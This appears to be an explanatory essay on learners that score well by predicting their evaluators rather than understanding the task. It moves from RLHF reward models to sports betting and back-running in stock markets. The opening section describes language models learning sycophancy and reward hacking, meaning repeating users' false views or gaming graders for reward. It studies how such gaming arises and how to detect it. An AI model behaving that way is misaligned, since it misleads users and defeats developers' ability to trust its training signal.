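# When learners profit from tracking their evaluators instead of understanding the task

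## What it means to track an evaluator, and when it pays

Steam chasing is a way of betting on sport that requires only knowing when the odds jump, so the bettor may know nothing about either team. When heavy betting causes a jump at the major bookmakers, the steam chaser hurries to a slower bookmaker that still offers the old odds, according to Sports Illustrated's *Sports Gambling 101* (2020).

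When someone else's judgement produces the score, a learner can try to improve its score by getting better at the task or by getting better at predicting the evaluator. The learner might be a bettor, a trader, an employee or an AI model in training. The evaluator is whoever or whatever assigns the score, such as a rater, a market price, a manager, a vote or a piece of software. Here, tracking means earning a score by predicting or copying the evaluator's signal, while task modelling means earning it by working out the answer.

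### How a language model learns from scores

A language model is first trained to predict how a text continues. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a large model at this stage that receives an unfinished sentence about the US president in 2006. It names George W. Bush and then produces unrelated scraps of web text. Developers next train the model on sample questions and answers to teach it the format of a conversation, and then train it further using scores for its own answers.

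Training on scores is called reinforcement learning. The developer has the model write responses to a prompt, and some process rates them. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company wrote after an update had made ChatGPT too agreeable, describes the loop similarly and adds that the ratings combine several reward signals, each with its own weight. Nobody has to show the model an ideal answer at this stage, because the algorithm needs only a score and makes whatever raised it more frequent.

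Many requests have no single correct answer that a program could look up. Lambert's example is a request to explain opportunity cost in economics, where a good response has to be clear and complete as well as accurate. For requests like this, developers collect human preferences: people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, so that it can stand in for the people during the long training run. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A widely used formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response a reward *r* and sets

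P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If responses A and B have equal rewards, the model predicts that raters will choose each half the time. If A's reward is one point higher, they are predicted to choose A 73% of the time, and if it is two points higher, 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the rewards that best match the choices people made. This procedure does not reward truth as such. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) therefore interpret any systematic bias in a learned reward as a reflection of the raters' own preferences.

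Reinforcement learning can then increase the tilt. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. In the idealised version of this set-up, the trained model's probability for a response is the original probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the response's reward, and β measures how strongly the training pushes towards higher reward. Suppose the original model writes two responses equally often, and their rewards differ by one point. At β = 1 the trained model writes the favoured response 73% of the time, the same share as among the raters. At β = 3 the figure is 95%, so the model almost always chooses a response that the raters preferred by less than three to one.

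For other tasks, a program can check the answer. If the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20 (Lambert's example again), a short program extracts the final number from the response, compares it with 77, and returns a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For code, the checker runs the model's program against tests with known results. These rewards need no reward model and don't depend on the raters' taste.

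A lot of training falls in between. Developers write rubrics (lists of criteria for a particular prompt) and have another language model apply them, or they have an AI judge make the comparisons that people used to make. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI-generated preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. A learner trying to predict its evaluator can gain much more from bias than from noise, because bias is systematic.

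### A thousand yes/no questions

Suppose an evaluator judges 1,000 yes/no questions and gets 800 of them right. A learner answers the same questions and earns a point each time its answer matches the evaluator's verdict. Of the evaluator's 200 mistakes, 50 are random. The other 150 occur because the evaluator accepts the view of the user asking the question whenever the user has stated one, and in those 150 cases the view is false.

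A perfect task modeller knows every true answer but scores 800, because it loses a point wherever the evaluator went wrong. A learner that also knows the rule repeats the user's false view in those 150 cases and scores 950. A learner that can see the verdicts before it answers copies them and scores 1,000 without needing any knowledge of the task.

| Learner | Score from the evaluator | True answers given |
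|---|---|---|
| Knows every answer | 800 | 1,000 |
| Knows every answer and the rule | 950 | 850 |
| Sees the verdicts | 1,000 | 800 |

The scores rank the three learners in exactly the opposite order from their accuracy.

Repeating the user's false view is a case of sycophancy, which Shapira and colleagues define as a tendency to endorse what a user states or implies even at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. A user can imply a view through the wording of a question, such as by asking why the so-called experts lie about climate change. A mistake the model would have made without any hint from the user is not sycophancy. (Some researchers use the word more broadly, to include flattery or a reluctance to push back when no fact is at stake.) An evaluator biased toward agreement with the user rewards opposite answers to two users who hold opposite views, so collecting questions from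 both sides of an issue does not cancel the bias.

If all 200 mistakes are random, knowing the evaluator doesn't help the learner. Switching from the true answer to the false one gains a point with probability 0.2 and loses one with probability 0.8, so the true answer is the best available prediction of the verdict. A learner that cannot see the verdicts therefore has no strategy with an expected score above 800.

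*Checking the Checkers* (2026) draws the same distinction for the automatic checkers that score language models. An error is random if, once we know whether the response is correct, nothing else about the question or the response affects the chance of the error. It is systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger a systematic error or to avoid it. Random errors only weaken the training signal, by the factor

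J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong responses that the checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct responses that it rejects. In the all-random version of the example both rates are 0.2, which makes J equal to 0.6, and each further question that the learner gets right adds 0.6 of a point to its expected score instead of a full point. Learning gets slower but still heads towards the truth. Nor is every systematic error useful to a learner: *Checking the Checkers* calls a wrongful acceptance exploitable only when the model produces the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

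Perfect knowledge of the task is a generous assumption, though, and tracking does even better without it. For the evaluator with the rule, suppose that users stated a view on 400 of the questions, and that 250 of those views were true and 150 false. A learner that knows only the rule repeats the user's view on all 400, matches the evaluator every time, and guesses on the remaining 600. It can expect 700 points. A learner that works each question out and gets three quarters of them right, with its errors spread evenly, can expect 650. It would have to get about 833 questions right to draw level, even though the rule takes less work to learn than the task.

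### Copying, anticipating, exploiting, changing

Four activities are easy to lump together as tracking, and they call for different skills.

The learner that sees the verdicts is copying a visible signal, and so is the steam chaser. Google DeepMind (2020) gives the everyday example of a student who copies a classmate's homework instead of learning the material. Copying requires access to the signal, and it also requires speed when many people have access. People in the business interviewed for *Cats, Mice, Handicappers, Touts, And Sportsbooks* (Edelstein, 2025) said that subscribers who pay for successful sports bettors' picks may have between one and 10 seconds to place a bet before the odds change.

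Predicting how the signal will change is harder, because there is nothing to copy yet. A trader who expects other investors to think less of a share next month sells it today, whatever the company is worth. The trader needs to understand the other investors reasonably well, but doesn't need to know about the company's products.

Exploiting the evaluator's predictable errors raised the score from 800 to 950. To do this, a learner needs a rule about where the evaluator goes wrong, and the rule has to hold long enough for the learner to pick it up and use it. Some task knowledge still helps, because the rule doesn't cover most of the questions. The learner that had only the rule scored 700.

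A learner with enough influence can also change the signal. Sports Illustrated describes betting syndicates that do this. For example, with Green Bay favoured over Detroit by 8.5 points, a syndicate bets heavily on Green Bay until the bookmakers raise the margin to 9.5, then places a larger bet on Detroit, which now pays out even if Detroit loses by nine. The first bet is a decoy for anyone who copies the movement in the odds. Sellers of picks use decoys too. Edelstein reports that Edward Golden, who runs such a service, tells subscribers to prepare a bet without saying whether it is real, so that nobody who reads the message can safely act on it before he tells them to place it.

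### Payment by outcome and payment by opinion

In the thousand-question example, the evaluator's verdict is final. But a bookmaker pays a steam chaser according to the result of the game, so the odds are a source of information for the chaser, worth copying only to the extent that they are right.

Suppose the thousand questions were scored against the true answers instead of the evaluator's opinions. The perfect task modeller would now earn 1,000 points, the learner that follows the rule 850 and the copier 800. Copying could still help a learner that would get 700 questions right on its own, because it would gain 100 points by deferring to an evaluator that gets 800 right. That is legitimate, and people often defer to better-informed judgement. But the copier can never be more accurate than its source. When the evaluator's mistakes are predictable, a learner scored on opinion gains by repeating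 them, while one scored on truth gains by spotting them and answering differently, as a bettor does who finds odds that are wrong in some regular way.

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, the economist Keynes made this distinction for investors. He used "enterprise" for forecasting what an asset will yield over its whole life and "speculation" for forecasting the psychology of the market. An investor who buys a share to keep depends on its yield, which is an outcome, while one who plans to sell in three months depends on what other people will pay by then, which is an opinion. Keynes imagined an investor who can buy an asset for 25 and believes it is worth 30, but expects the market to value it at 20 in three months. Buying would be foolish even if the figure of 30 is sound. Keynes regarded speculation as an inevitable result of markets organised around easy selling,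 not of any perversity in the investors.

Preference rewards depend on evaluators' opinions. Checkable rewards depend more closely on outcomes, although a checker is still an evaluator, and a set of tests covers only the cases that someone thought to test. Shapira and colleagues treat a bias in a checkable reward as a fault in the specification, since a correctly specified checker would distinguish good responses from bad. By contrast, a reward model that favours agreement because its raters did has faithfully reproduced their choices, as it was trained to do.

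A model that has learned to please its raters may go on pleasing them on questions it has never seen, so the resulting behaviour is not a failure to generalise. Lambert distinguishes overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones, from over-optimisation, where the model improves at what the reward model scores while the quality people wanted stops improving or declines.

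### Why equal scores do not reveal the strategy

A learner that knows all 1,000 answers can score 800. A learner that knows none of them can also score 800 on average if it sees the verdicts on 600 questions and tosses a coin for the other 400. If the visible verdicts are as accurate as the rest, about 680 of the second learner's answers are true.

Inspecting individual answers does not necessarily show which learner is tracking the evaluator. The perfect task modeller and the learner that also knows the rule give identical answers to 850 of the 1,000 questions, and a test of only those 850 would give both 800 points. The problem can be worse with checkable rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) points out that a checker cannot distinguish a correct answer that a model derived honestly from one that it took from a hacked answer key.

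*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem for models and their graders, the automated processes that score them. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model that aims at the grader's approval behaves the same way as one that aims at the intended goal. More training of the same kind may not separate the two, because a model that correctly anticipates its grader also earns full reward on the new questions, which leaves training nothing to penalise.

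Telling the strategies apart requires a change that separates the signal from the truth. Hiding the verdicts drops the copier in the example to about 500 points, and deleting the users' stated views leaves the rule with no input. The most direct test is to ask questions that the evaluator is known to get wrong and check whether the learner gives the evaluator's answer or the correct one. But this requires someone who already has the right answers, and evaluators are often used because such people are scarce.

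## Beating bookmakers with their own odds

In sports betting, the right answer is known once a game ends, so anyone with enough results can check how accurate the odds were and how much a bettor could have earned by relying on them.

European bookmakers quote odds as the total payout for each unit staked. A winning $1 bet at odds of 2.00 returns $2, including the original dollar. If an outcome has probability p, a $1 bet on it at odds ω has an average profit of

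p × ω − 1

The odds are fair when the expected profit is zero, which happens at ω = 1/p. The implied probability, 1/ω, is the chance of winning at which the bet would break even. Odds of 2.00 imply a 50% chance, and odds of 4.00 imply 25%.

Bookmakers make money by offering slightly less than fair odds. Suppose one quotes 2.00 for a home win, 3.50 for a draw and 3.80 for an away win. The implied probabilities are 50%, 28.6% and 26.3%, which add up to 104.9%. Exactly one of the three results will happen, so the true probabilities add up to 100%, and the extra 4.9 points are the bookmaker's margin. If the bookmaker has spread the margin evenly, a bettor with no special knowledge loses, on average, nearly five cents per dollar staked.

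### Why a slow bookmaker can lose money

A steam chaser waits for a jump in the odds, which bettors call a steam move. Awad writes in *What is a steam move?*, a help page from a betting site, that professionals and syndicates who stake $25,000 to $100,000 at a time can cause one.

Suppose two bookmakers both offer 2.20 on a team, and heavy betting pushes the faster one down to 2.00. If the new odds are accurate apart from a 5% margin, the team's chance of winning is about 47.6%, and a bet at the slower bookmaker's 2.20 has an expected profit of 4.8%. If the old odds had been accurate, the same bet would lose about as much on average, so the steam chaser's profit comes entirely from the slower bookmaker's delay in updating its odds.

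The delay exists, at least in European football. *New Entry and Strategic Group Emergence in the Soccer Betting Market* (Bruce, Oikonomidis and colleagues, 2021) recorded the odds for 2,132 matches at eight moments, from a day before kick-off to one second before. SBOBet, a large online bookmaker with mostly Asian customers, changed its odds an average of 5.36 times per match, out of a possible seven, while Ladbrokes, a British chain with betting shops, changed them 0.8 times. Ladbrokes was following SBOBet rather than the reverse, since the two bookmakers' previous odds explained about 9% of the variation in Ladbrokes's next change but only 0.2% of the variation in SBOBet's.

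SBOBet accepts large bets from well-informed customers and moves its odds in response. Ladbrokes discourages such customers, so it doesn't see their bets. Bruce and colleagues argue that Ladbrokes gets the same information later, and at little risk, by moving towards SBOBet's odds. So Ladbrokes is tracking too, rather like traders who infer information from other people's orders. Until it catches up, anyone who has seen SBOBet's new odds can still bet at Ladbrokes' old ones. The data include only eight snapshots per match, too few to show how many minutes a steam chaser would have had.

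### Average odds as a forecast

Kaunitz, Zhong and Kreiner (2017), in *Beating the bookies with their own numbers*, estimated the probability of each football result from bookmakers' odds, without modelling the game or relying on a sudden move in the odds. For each possible result, they averaged the odds of three to 32 bookmakers and took the inverse as the consensus probability, p_cons. They then compared this probability with how often each result occurred over ten years of games. The two rose together almost exactly. Home wins were about 3.4 percentage points less frequent than the consensus probability, and away wins about 3.7 points less, as expected if the average odds include a margin for the bookmaker.

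Their rule was to take the highest odds on offer and bet only if

max odds > 1 / (p_cons − 0.05)

If the mean odds on a home win are 2.00, p_cons is 0.50 and the threshold is 1/0.45, or 2.22. A bookmaker offering 2.30 exceeds the threshold, so the rule is to bet. The estimated true chance of a home win is 0.50 − 0.034 = 0.466, so the expected profit is 0.466 × 2.30 − 1, or about 7% of the stake.

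Subtracting five percentage points hardly changes a favourite's estimated chance, but it halves that of an outsider with mean odds of 10, so the best odds would have to exceed 20. As a result, the selected bets had average odds of about 2.30, and only 2% were on draws. This was probably an advantage, because average odds are a poorer guide to an outsider's chances. Hegarty and Whelan (2023), in *Forecasting Soccer Matches with Betting Odds*, found a strong favourite–longshot bias in this type of football odds, meaning that bets on outsiders lose more than bets on favourites.

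A bettor following the rule doesn't have to know more than the bookmakers as a group, only more than the one that takes the bet. Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, work out a simple version. Two people, A and B, estimate the probability of an event, bet at the midpoint of their estimates, and stake in proportion to their disagreement. If neither is biased, A gains on average

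κ (σ_B² − σ_A²) / 4

where σ² is the average squared error of each person's estimate and κ sets the size of the stakes. The more accurate side gains, however it came by its estimate. If 16 bookmakers made independent errors of equal size, their average would have a sixteenth of the squared error of any one of them. Real bookmakers copy each other, so the advantage is smaller than that.

Kaunitz and colleagues explain that bookmakers sometimes offer more than fair odds to attract customers, or to draw bets to one side when people have bet too much on the other.

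### Four tests of the rule

The tests moved in stages from historical data to real money, and each bet was $50. For comparison, a random strategy also took the best available odds but chose games and outcomes by chance.

| Test | Bets | Return | Random bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing odds, 2005–2015 | 56,435 | 3.5% | −3.32% |
| Odds one to five hours before the game, September 2015 – February 2016 | 6,994 | 9.9% | 0.2% |
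| Paper trading, March – April 2016 | 407 | 5.5% | |
| Real money, April – September 2016 | 265 | 8.5% | |
| Last two combined | 672 | 6.2% | −0.7% |

The first test covered 479,440 games in 818 leagues and produced a simulated profit of $98,865. Chance cannot explain a profit that large. But the researchers chose 0.05 by comparing simulated returns for values between 0.01 and 0.1, apparently on the same games, which would inflate the profit somewhat. The outlying bookmaker also seems to have been right sometimes. The consensus estimate implied that 45.9% of the 56,435 selected bets would win, but 44.4% did, a shortfall of about seven standard errors.

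Nobody can place thousands of bets at the last odds before kick-off, so the second test used odds that the researchers' scripts had recorded for 31,074 games as the odds changed. The return nearly tripled. Random bets also did better, roughly breaking even, which is surprising because bookmakers charge a margin. A possible explanation is that some of the best listed odds were out of date.

In the paper trading, a program displayed recommended bets, and a person checked each one on the bookmaker's site before recording it, without staking money. About 30% of the displayed odds had already changed. To account for this, the researchers reran their simulation with a random 30% of the games removed, and it stayed profitable. However, the odds that change first are unlikely to be a random sample. A bookmaker has the most reason to correct the odds that are furthest from other bookmakers' odds,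 and bets at those odds have the highest expected profit.

The last two tests avoid this problem because somebody had confirmed that each bet was available, but they are small. The real bets earned $957.50. The paper reports this as a return of 8.5%, although on 265 stakes of $50 it would be 7.2%. With so few bets, the standard error of the return is about seven percentage points. Over the two tests combined, a random strategy would have done at least as well about one time in 11 (p = 0.089). So although there is strong evidence that bookmakers listed odds that were too generous, the evidence that a person could collect the profit is much weaker.

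Later results with similar strategies agree. Networked's *A view from the Pinnacle*, a newsletter article with data up to the 2025–26 season, took its probabilities from a single bookmaker, Pinnacle, which has a reputation for accurate odds. It simulated a bet whenever another bookmaker offered better odds than those probabilities justified. The 31,247 bets returned 3.6%, close to the expected 3.8%. In *Closing Line Value (CLV) demystified by expert Joseph Buchdahl*, Buchdahl reports a 3.4% return, against an expected 4.0%, from nearly 20,000 bets with a system based on the wisdom of the crowd. Buchdahl also compiled the archive that Networked used, so the two results may share data.

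The newest figures are less encouraging. With Pinnacle's closing odds since the 2023–24 season, Networked got 1.9% on 6,806 bets where it expected 4.2%. That could be bad luck, or, as Networked suggests, citing Buchdahl, bettors exploiting price differences between bookmakers may be pushing Pinnacle's closing odds away from the right value, which would mean that the people who use Pinnacle as their guide are making it less accurate.

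### A gap is not a delay

The consensus bettor and the steam chaser can place the same bet, because a bookmaker that misses a move is left with odds that stand out. But the steam chaser bets only after odds have moved elsewhere, while the consensus bettor just needs odds far enough above the average. If a bookmaker has offered 2.30 all day while the average stayed at 2.00, the consensus bettor would bet and the steam chaser would not. In the earlier example, the steam chaser would take the slow bookmaker's 2.20, but the consensus bettor would not, because with an average of 2.00 the threshold is 2.22.

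They also fail in different ways. The steam chaser needs the latest move to be correct and must bet before slower bookmakers adjust, while the consensus bettor needs the average to be accurate. The consensus bettor can sometimes wait, because a bookmaker may leave generous odds up on purpose to attract customers. Bruce and colleagues cite earlier research in which opportunities to profit from differences between football bookmakers' odds lasted a median of 15.4 minutes. Kaunitz and colleagues did not sort their bets by why the odds differed, so some of their profit may have come from bookmakers that were slow to update.

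### The closing line as a test of skill

A bettor who took odds of 2.20 on a team that closed at 2.00 got odds 10% higher than the last ones available. Bettors call this closing line value, and many treat it as the best evidence of skill. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020), a paper on making a profit without a better model than the bookmaker's, gives the usual reason: closing odds are harder to beat than opening odds because they already include information from other bettors.

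Closing line value is also a much faster test than profit, as Buchdahl points out. An even-money bet wins or loses a whole unit, so luck dominates the results for a long time. A bettor with a true advantage of 3% needs about 4,400 such bets before the average profit is two standard errors above zero. If the same bettor's closing line value also averages 3% and typically varies by 10 percentage points from bet to bet, about 45 bets are enough.

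Closing line value measures how well someone anticipated the odds. A steam chaser who takes 2.20 after the rest of the market has moved to 2.00 will usually pass the test without knowing anything about the teams. A bettor whose own stake pushes the odds down, or a seller of tips whose subscribers all bet at once, may also pass if the odds don't recover before the market closes.

Passing does not guarantee a profit either. In *The Truth about Closing Line Value*, Whelan compared odds from American bookmakers with the closing line for 3,670 professional basketball games and sorted the bets into ten equal groups by closing line value. About half the bets had beaten the closing line, but three of the five groups with positive values did not make money. The second-best group beat the line by 5% on average and earned 0.2%. The expected return was about 0.3%, because the bookmakers' margin means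 that bets at closing odds lose 4.5%, and a 5% improvement barely offsets that loss. Only the top tenth made a substantial profit, 11.4%, and bettors cannot know in advance which group a bet will fall into.

Whelan mentions an even clearer case from college basketball, where the easiest way to beat the closing line is to bet early on heavy underdogs. Their closing odds are so poor that these bets lose money even at the better early odds. A bettor who learned that rule could go broke despite scoring well on closing line value for years.

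### Do the odds improve as they move?

The closing line is a reasonable yardstick only if late odds predict results better than early ones. They usually do, but only slightly. In the football data from SBOBet and Ladbrokes, both bookmakers' closing odds were more accurate than their odds a day earlier. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (Angelini and De Angelis, 2026) reports the same for 1,421 professional basketball games on Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if a team wins. Over the last 24 hours, the Brier score (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where lower is better) fell from 0.204 to 0.199. The price changes were informative, since a rise of 10 points in the price went with a rise of about 13 points in the chance of winning.

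Evidence from American football is mixed. Alpha Architect's *An intra-week efficiency analysis of bookie-quoted NFL betting lines in NYC* summarises a study by Miller and Rapach of the 1972 season. A single person set the first line of the week, eight to ten bettors shaped the next, and the wider public shaped the last. The lines gained information at each stage but kept some biases about popular teams. *The Performance of Betting Lines for Predicting the Outcome of NFL Games* (2012) found no significant difference between opening and closing lines. The line moved by two points or more in only about 10% of the games in its data, so there was little movement to learn from.

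Baseball is the main exception. *Inefficient Forecasts at the Sportsbook* tracked four bookmakers' odds from opening to closing for 3,681 major league games. For weekend day games, forecasts at the start of the game were significantly worse than those 90 minutes earlier, despite the additional information available. The odds also tended to overreact, and moves were often partly reversed. Bouchard (2019), an undergraduate thesis on more than 88,000 baseball games, likewise found that larger moves were less accurate on average. A steam chaser in these markets would often be copying a mistake, and might do better by waiting and betting the other way.

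In pool betting, where the winners share the money staked, the final odds seem to react too little. *Are Final Market Prices Sufficient for Information Aggregation?* (2025) found that bets whose odds fell in the last five minutes earned more than their final odds would suggest. At typical odds, returns differed about 14 times as much with a 10% move in those minutes as with a 10% difference in the final odds. But bettors can't use this, because they can see the full move only once betting has closed.

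Even when prices are visibly slow to adjust, trading on the delay may not be profitable after costs. During live games, Angelini and De Angelis estimated each team's chance of winning from the score, the time left and other public facts. When that estimate moved by 10 points in a minute, the Kalshi price immediately moved by only about 6.4 points, then continued in the same direction over the next few minutes. A trader who bought at the sellers' asking price and sold at the buyers' offer price would still have lost money on average.

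### Limiting the customer

Kaunitz and colleagues instead stopped because, a few months after they began betting real money, bookmakers started to inspect their bets by hand, refuse them or cap them far below $50. Screenshots in the paper show maximum bets of $10.45 at Betway and $1.25 at Sportingbet. The limits also spoiled the experiment, because the bets bookmakers still accepted were probably not a fair sample of those the rule selected.

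Grant, Oikonomidis and colleagues, in *New entry, strategic diversity and efficiency in soccer betting markets*, found the same defence across the industry. Some bookmakers change their odds rarely and actively restrict informed customers. Others adjust their odds to balance the money on each side and impose few restrictions. The first kind can leave profitable differences in its odds for a long time because it controls who may bet on them, so such differences are weak evidence that anyone could have made money.

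A bookmaker can recognise and restrict informed customers without waiting for them to win. Rex Beyers, a veteran bookmaker, told the trade publication InGame that in the short term "beating the number" matters more than winning a bet. Bookmakers watch for accounts that regularly beat the closing line, the final odds before an event starts. This test cannot distinguish someone who understands the game from someone who copies odds, but the bookmaker doesn't need it to, because both cost it money.

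The number of people this affects is less clear. *Do online sportsbooks limit or ban winners* quotes a May 2025 report by the Wyoming Gaming Commission that bookmakers limit fewer than 1% of the state's sports bettors, mostly for some form of cheating. Consistent winners are rare too, so that small group could still include many of them. The only practice that troubled the commission was limiting customers for finding errors in the odds and betting on them, which is all that Kaunitz and colleagues had done.

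## Traders who profit from other traders' orders

Bookmakers can refuse a customer who wins too often, but market makers on a stock exchange usually don't know whose order they are filling. They have to set prices that allow for the chance that a trader knows something they don't, so prices rise when people buy and fall when people sell. A trader who works out that a well-informed fund is buying a share can try to profit by buying it too, without having any view of the company, much as a steam chaser bets after a jump in the odds.

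### Kyle's model of an informed trader

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) describes a market for a single asset with three kinds of participant. One informed trader knows the asset's true value, v. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the value, such as needing cash, and their combined order, u, is random. Market makers set the price and trade whatever quantity balances the other orders.

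Before trading starts, everyone except the informed trader has the same best guess of the value, p0. The true value is normally distributed around p0 with variance Σ0, so the guess is typically off by about one standard deviation, √Σ0. The noise traders' order averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ_u shares.

Trading then takes two steps. First, the informed trader chooses an order, x, knowing v but not u, while the noise traders place theirs. Then the market makers, who see only the total, x + u, set the price equal to the average value of the asset given that total. Competition between them rules out any other price, and they break even on average.

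The informed trader has to weigh the size of the order against its effect on the price. If the price rises by λ dollars for each share ordered, and the asset is worth d dollars more than p0, buying x shares earns (d − λx)x on average. This is highest at x = d/(2λ). The market makers, for their part, need the λ that makes their price right on average when the informed trader behaves this way. Only one pair of linear rules satisfies both conditions:

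x = β(v − p0), with β = σ_u/√Σ0

p = p0 + λ(x + u), with λ = √Σ0/(2σ_u)

Suppose √Σ0 is $4 and σ_u is 1,000 shares. Then β is 250 shares per dollar and λ is $0.002 per share. If the asset is worth $4 more than p0, the informed trader buys 1,000 shares, the price rises by $2 on average, and the expected profit is $2 a share, or $2,000. Buying 1,500 shares would raise the price by $3 on average and earn only $1 a share, or $1,500. Buying 500 would also earn $1,500, at $3 a share. Averaged over all the values the asset might have, the expected profit is also $2,000, and it comes entirely from the noise traders.

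Market makers who see a total order of 1,000 shares can't tell who is buying, so they raise the price by $2. They would raise it by $4 if they knew the whole order came from the informed trader. Informed orders and noise orders vary by the same amount, so on average half of any total is noise, and half of the informed trader's private information gets into the price. If the standard deviation of noise orders, σ_u, doubles, the informed trader doubles the order and earns twice as much, but the price still reflects half of the information.

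### What one order gives away

Anyone who knows that an order for 1,000 shares came from the informed trader can divide it by 250 and conclude that the asset is worth $4 more than p0. This takes no research, but it does require knowing how the informed trader behaves (the value of β) and being certain who placed the order, since noise traders' orders are unrelated to the asset's value.

Suppose a tracker learns the size of the informed order just after the market has filled it, and a second round of trading follows with fresh noise. Half of the original variance remains, so the market's estimate is now typically off by √8, or $2.83. If the informed trader doesn't trade again, the tracker can trade in their place and expect to earn ½ × 2.83 × 1,000, about $1,410. If the informed trader does return, the two compete and each can expect about $670, so being tracked cuts the informed trader's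 expected profit in the second round by more than half.

Well-informed investors usually do buy again. When Kyle extends the model to many rounds, the informed trader spreads the purchases out so that the price takes longer to reflect what the trader knows. Real funds also split a large purchase into many small ones. But this makes the later purchases easier to predict from the earlier ones, so a tracker who was too slow to act on the first may still profit from the rest.

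### Adding noise to an order

Yang and Zhu (2020), in *Back-Running*, study such a tracker. Their "back-runner" is a trader whose only information is about the past orders of better-informed investors, unlike a broker who illegally trades ahead of a client's order. Their main example is "order anticipation", which the US Securities and Exchange Commission describes as detecting a large buyer or seller without misconduct, for example by running pattern-recognition software on public data.

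Their model has two rounds of Kyle's market. Informed investors place orders totalling X1 in the first round. Before the second, each back-runner receives a signal

s = X1 + ε

where ε is a random error. The back-runner also sees the first-round price, which already contains some of the same information, and so trades only on the difference between the signal and what the price suggested.

If the error is small, an investor whose orders follow a fixed rule gives everything away. Yang and Zhu find that the investor then does better to randomise. With a single informed investor, the first-round order becomes

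x1 = β1(v − p0) + z

where z is a random number of shares that the investor picks and nobody else knows. Picking z has a cost, because the investor sometimes buys too much and sometimes sells an asset that is worth buying. The benefit is that back-runners draw the wrong conclusion. For randomising to make sense, the two have to balance exactly, so that the investor expects the same total profit whichever z comes up. Otherwise the investor would simply choose the best one.

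The noise can be large. Suppose the figures are those used above, noise trading is the same in both rounds, and ten back-runners see the order exactly. Then β1 is about 169 shares per dollar and the standard deviation of z is about 614 shares, so an investor who knows that the asset is worth $4 more than its price will sell it in the first round about one time in seven. Without the noise, the size of the order would reveal the asset's value completely, but with it, the size accounts for only 55% of the variance in the asset's value.

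The investor doesn't benefit from randomising when the back-runners' signals are so poor that the error ε hides the order well enough. With ten back-runners, this requires the error in each signal to be about as large as all the noise trading in the market.

The next table compares three markets with these figures. The market without back-runners is Kyle's model with two rounds. A rough signal has an error with a standard deviation of 500 shares. Money amounts are expected values, rounded to the nearest $10.

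| | No back-runners | Ten with rough signals | Ten with exact signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed investor's profit | $3,510 | $2,710 | $2,720 |
| Back-runners' combined profit | – | $280 | $230 |
| Noise traders' loss | $3,510 | $2,990 | $2,950 |
| Private information in the price after round one | 31% | 24% | 25% |
| Private information in the price after round two | 65% | 74% | 75% |

Better signals leave the ten back-runners with less money and the investor with slightly more. Yang and Zhu call this surprising, and explain that when the signals improve, the investor adds more noise to the first order, and only the investor knows the amount, z. If z is 500 shares, the back-runners overestimate the asset's value and buy too much of it in the second round. The investor can then buy less, or sell to them at a price their own buying has raised.

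However, better-informed back-runners are also stronger competitors. The first competitor takes a lot of the investor's profit and the tenth takes little, but every extra back-runner adds another set of mistaken orders to trade against, so the result depends on the number of back-runners. With only two, going from an error of 250 shares to an exact signal raises their combined profit from about $565 to $600. The result compares markets in which everyone's signal improves at once, so it doesn't show that one back-runner out of ten would gain by blurring its own signal.

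The investor also loses far more than the back-runners gain. In the last column, the back-runners earn $230, but the investor is $790 worse off than without them. The other $560 goes to the noise traders, who lose less because each share they trade now moves the price less.

In this example, back-running makes prices less informative after the first round but more informative by the end. Yang and Zhu found that the effect of adding back-runners depends on the setting, though they had expected it to improve prices. When many back-runners have exact signals, adding more improves prices only if the second round has more noise trading than the first. When the signals are too imprecise for the investor to gain by randomising, making them more precise worsens the first-round price, because the investor trades less in that round and more later.

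The model has only two rounds of trading, and Yang and Zhu have not found a way to solve a version with many. Its noise traders trade the same amounts however much they lose, although real ones might leave. Its back-runners only back-run, whereas the firms suspected of back-running also supply shares to other traders as a business.

Some of the model's logic carries over to practice. A fund can randomise the size and timing of its trades, or how fast it works through an order. Yang and Zhu cite a study by Sağlam (2018), which found that orders cost more to complete when brokers executed them at regular intervals or in regular sizes, as one would expect if regularity makes an order easier to detect.

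A back-runner can also get the signal without seeing a fund's order. If total buying came to 1,300 shares and small private investors bought 300 of them, funds must have bought the other 1,000. In the United States, some trading firms pay retail brokers for the right to fill their customers' orders, so they know a good deal about what private investors are doing. Yang and Zhu estimate that back-runners could use this knowledge to earn between 0.05% and 0.3% of the value of retail trading, or billions of dollars a year. They assume that private investors are pure noise traders and make other simplifications in their model, so the estimate is only rough.

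### Seven hours in Stockholm

People usually suspect high-frequency traders of back-running. These firms trade their own money by computer at very high speed and try to end the day holding few shares. When a fund buys shares over several hours, such a firm could be doing one of several things, each of which leaves different traces. A market maker sells to the fund, and the price falls back once the buying stops. A predator who knows that the fund is forced to buy will buy early and sell to it later at a higher price, and the price again falls back afterwards. A back-runner needs time to notice the order, so it joins late, and it makes money only if the fund was right about the share and the price stays up.

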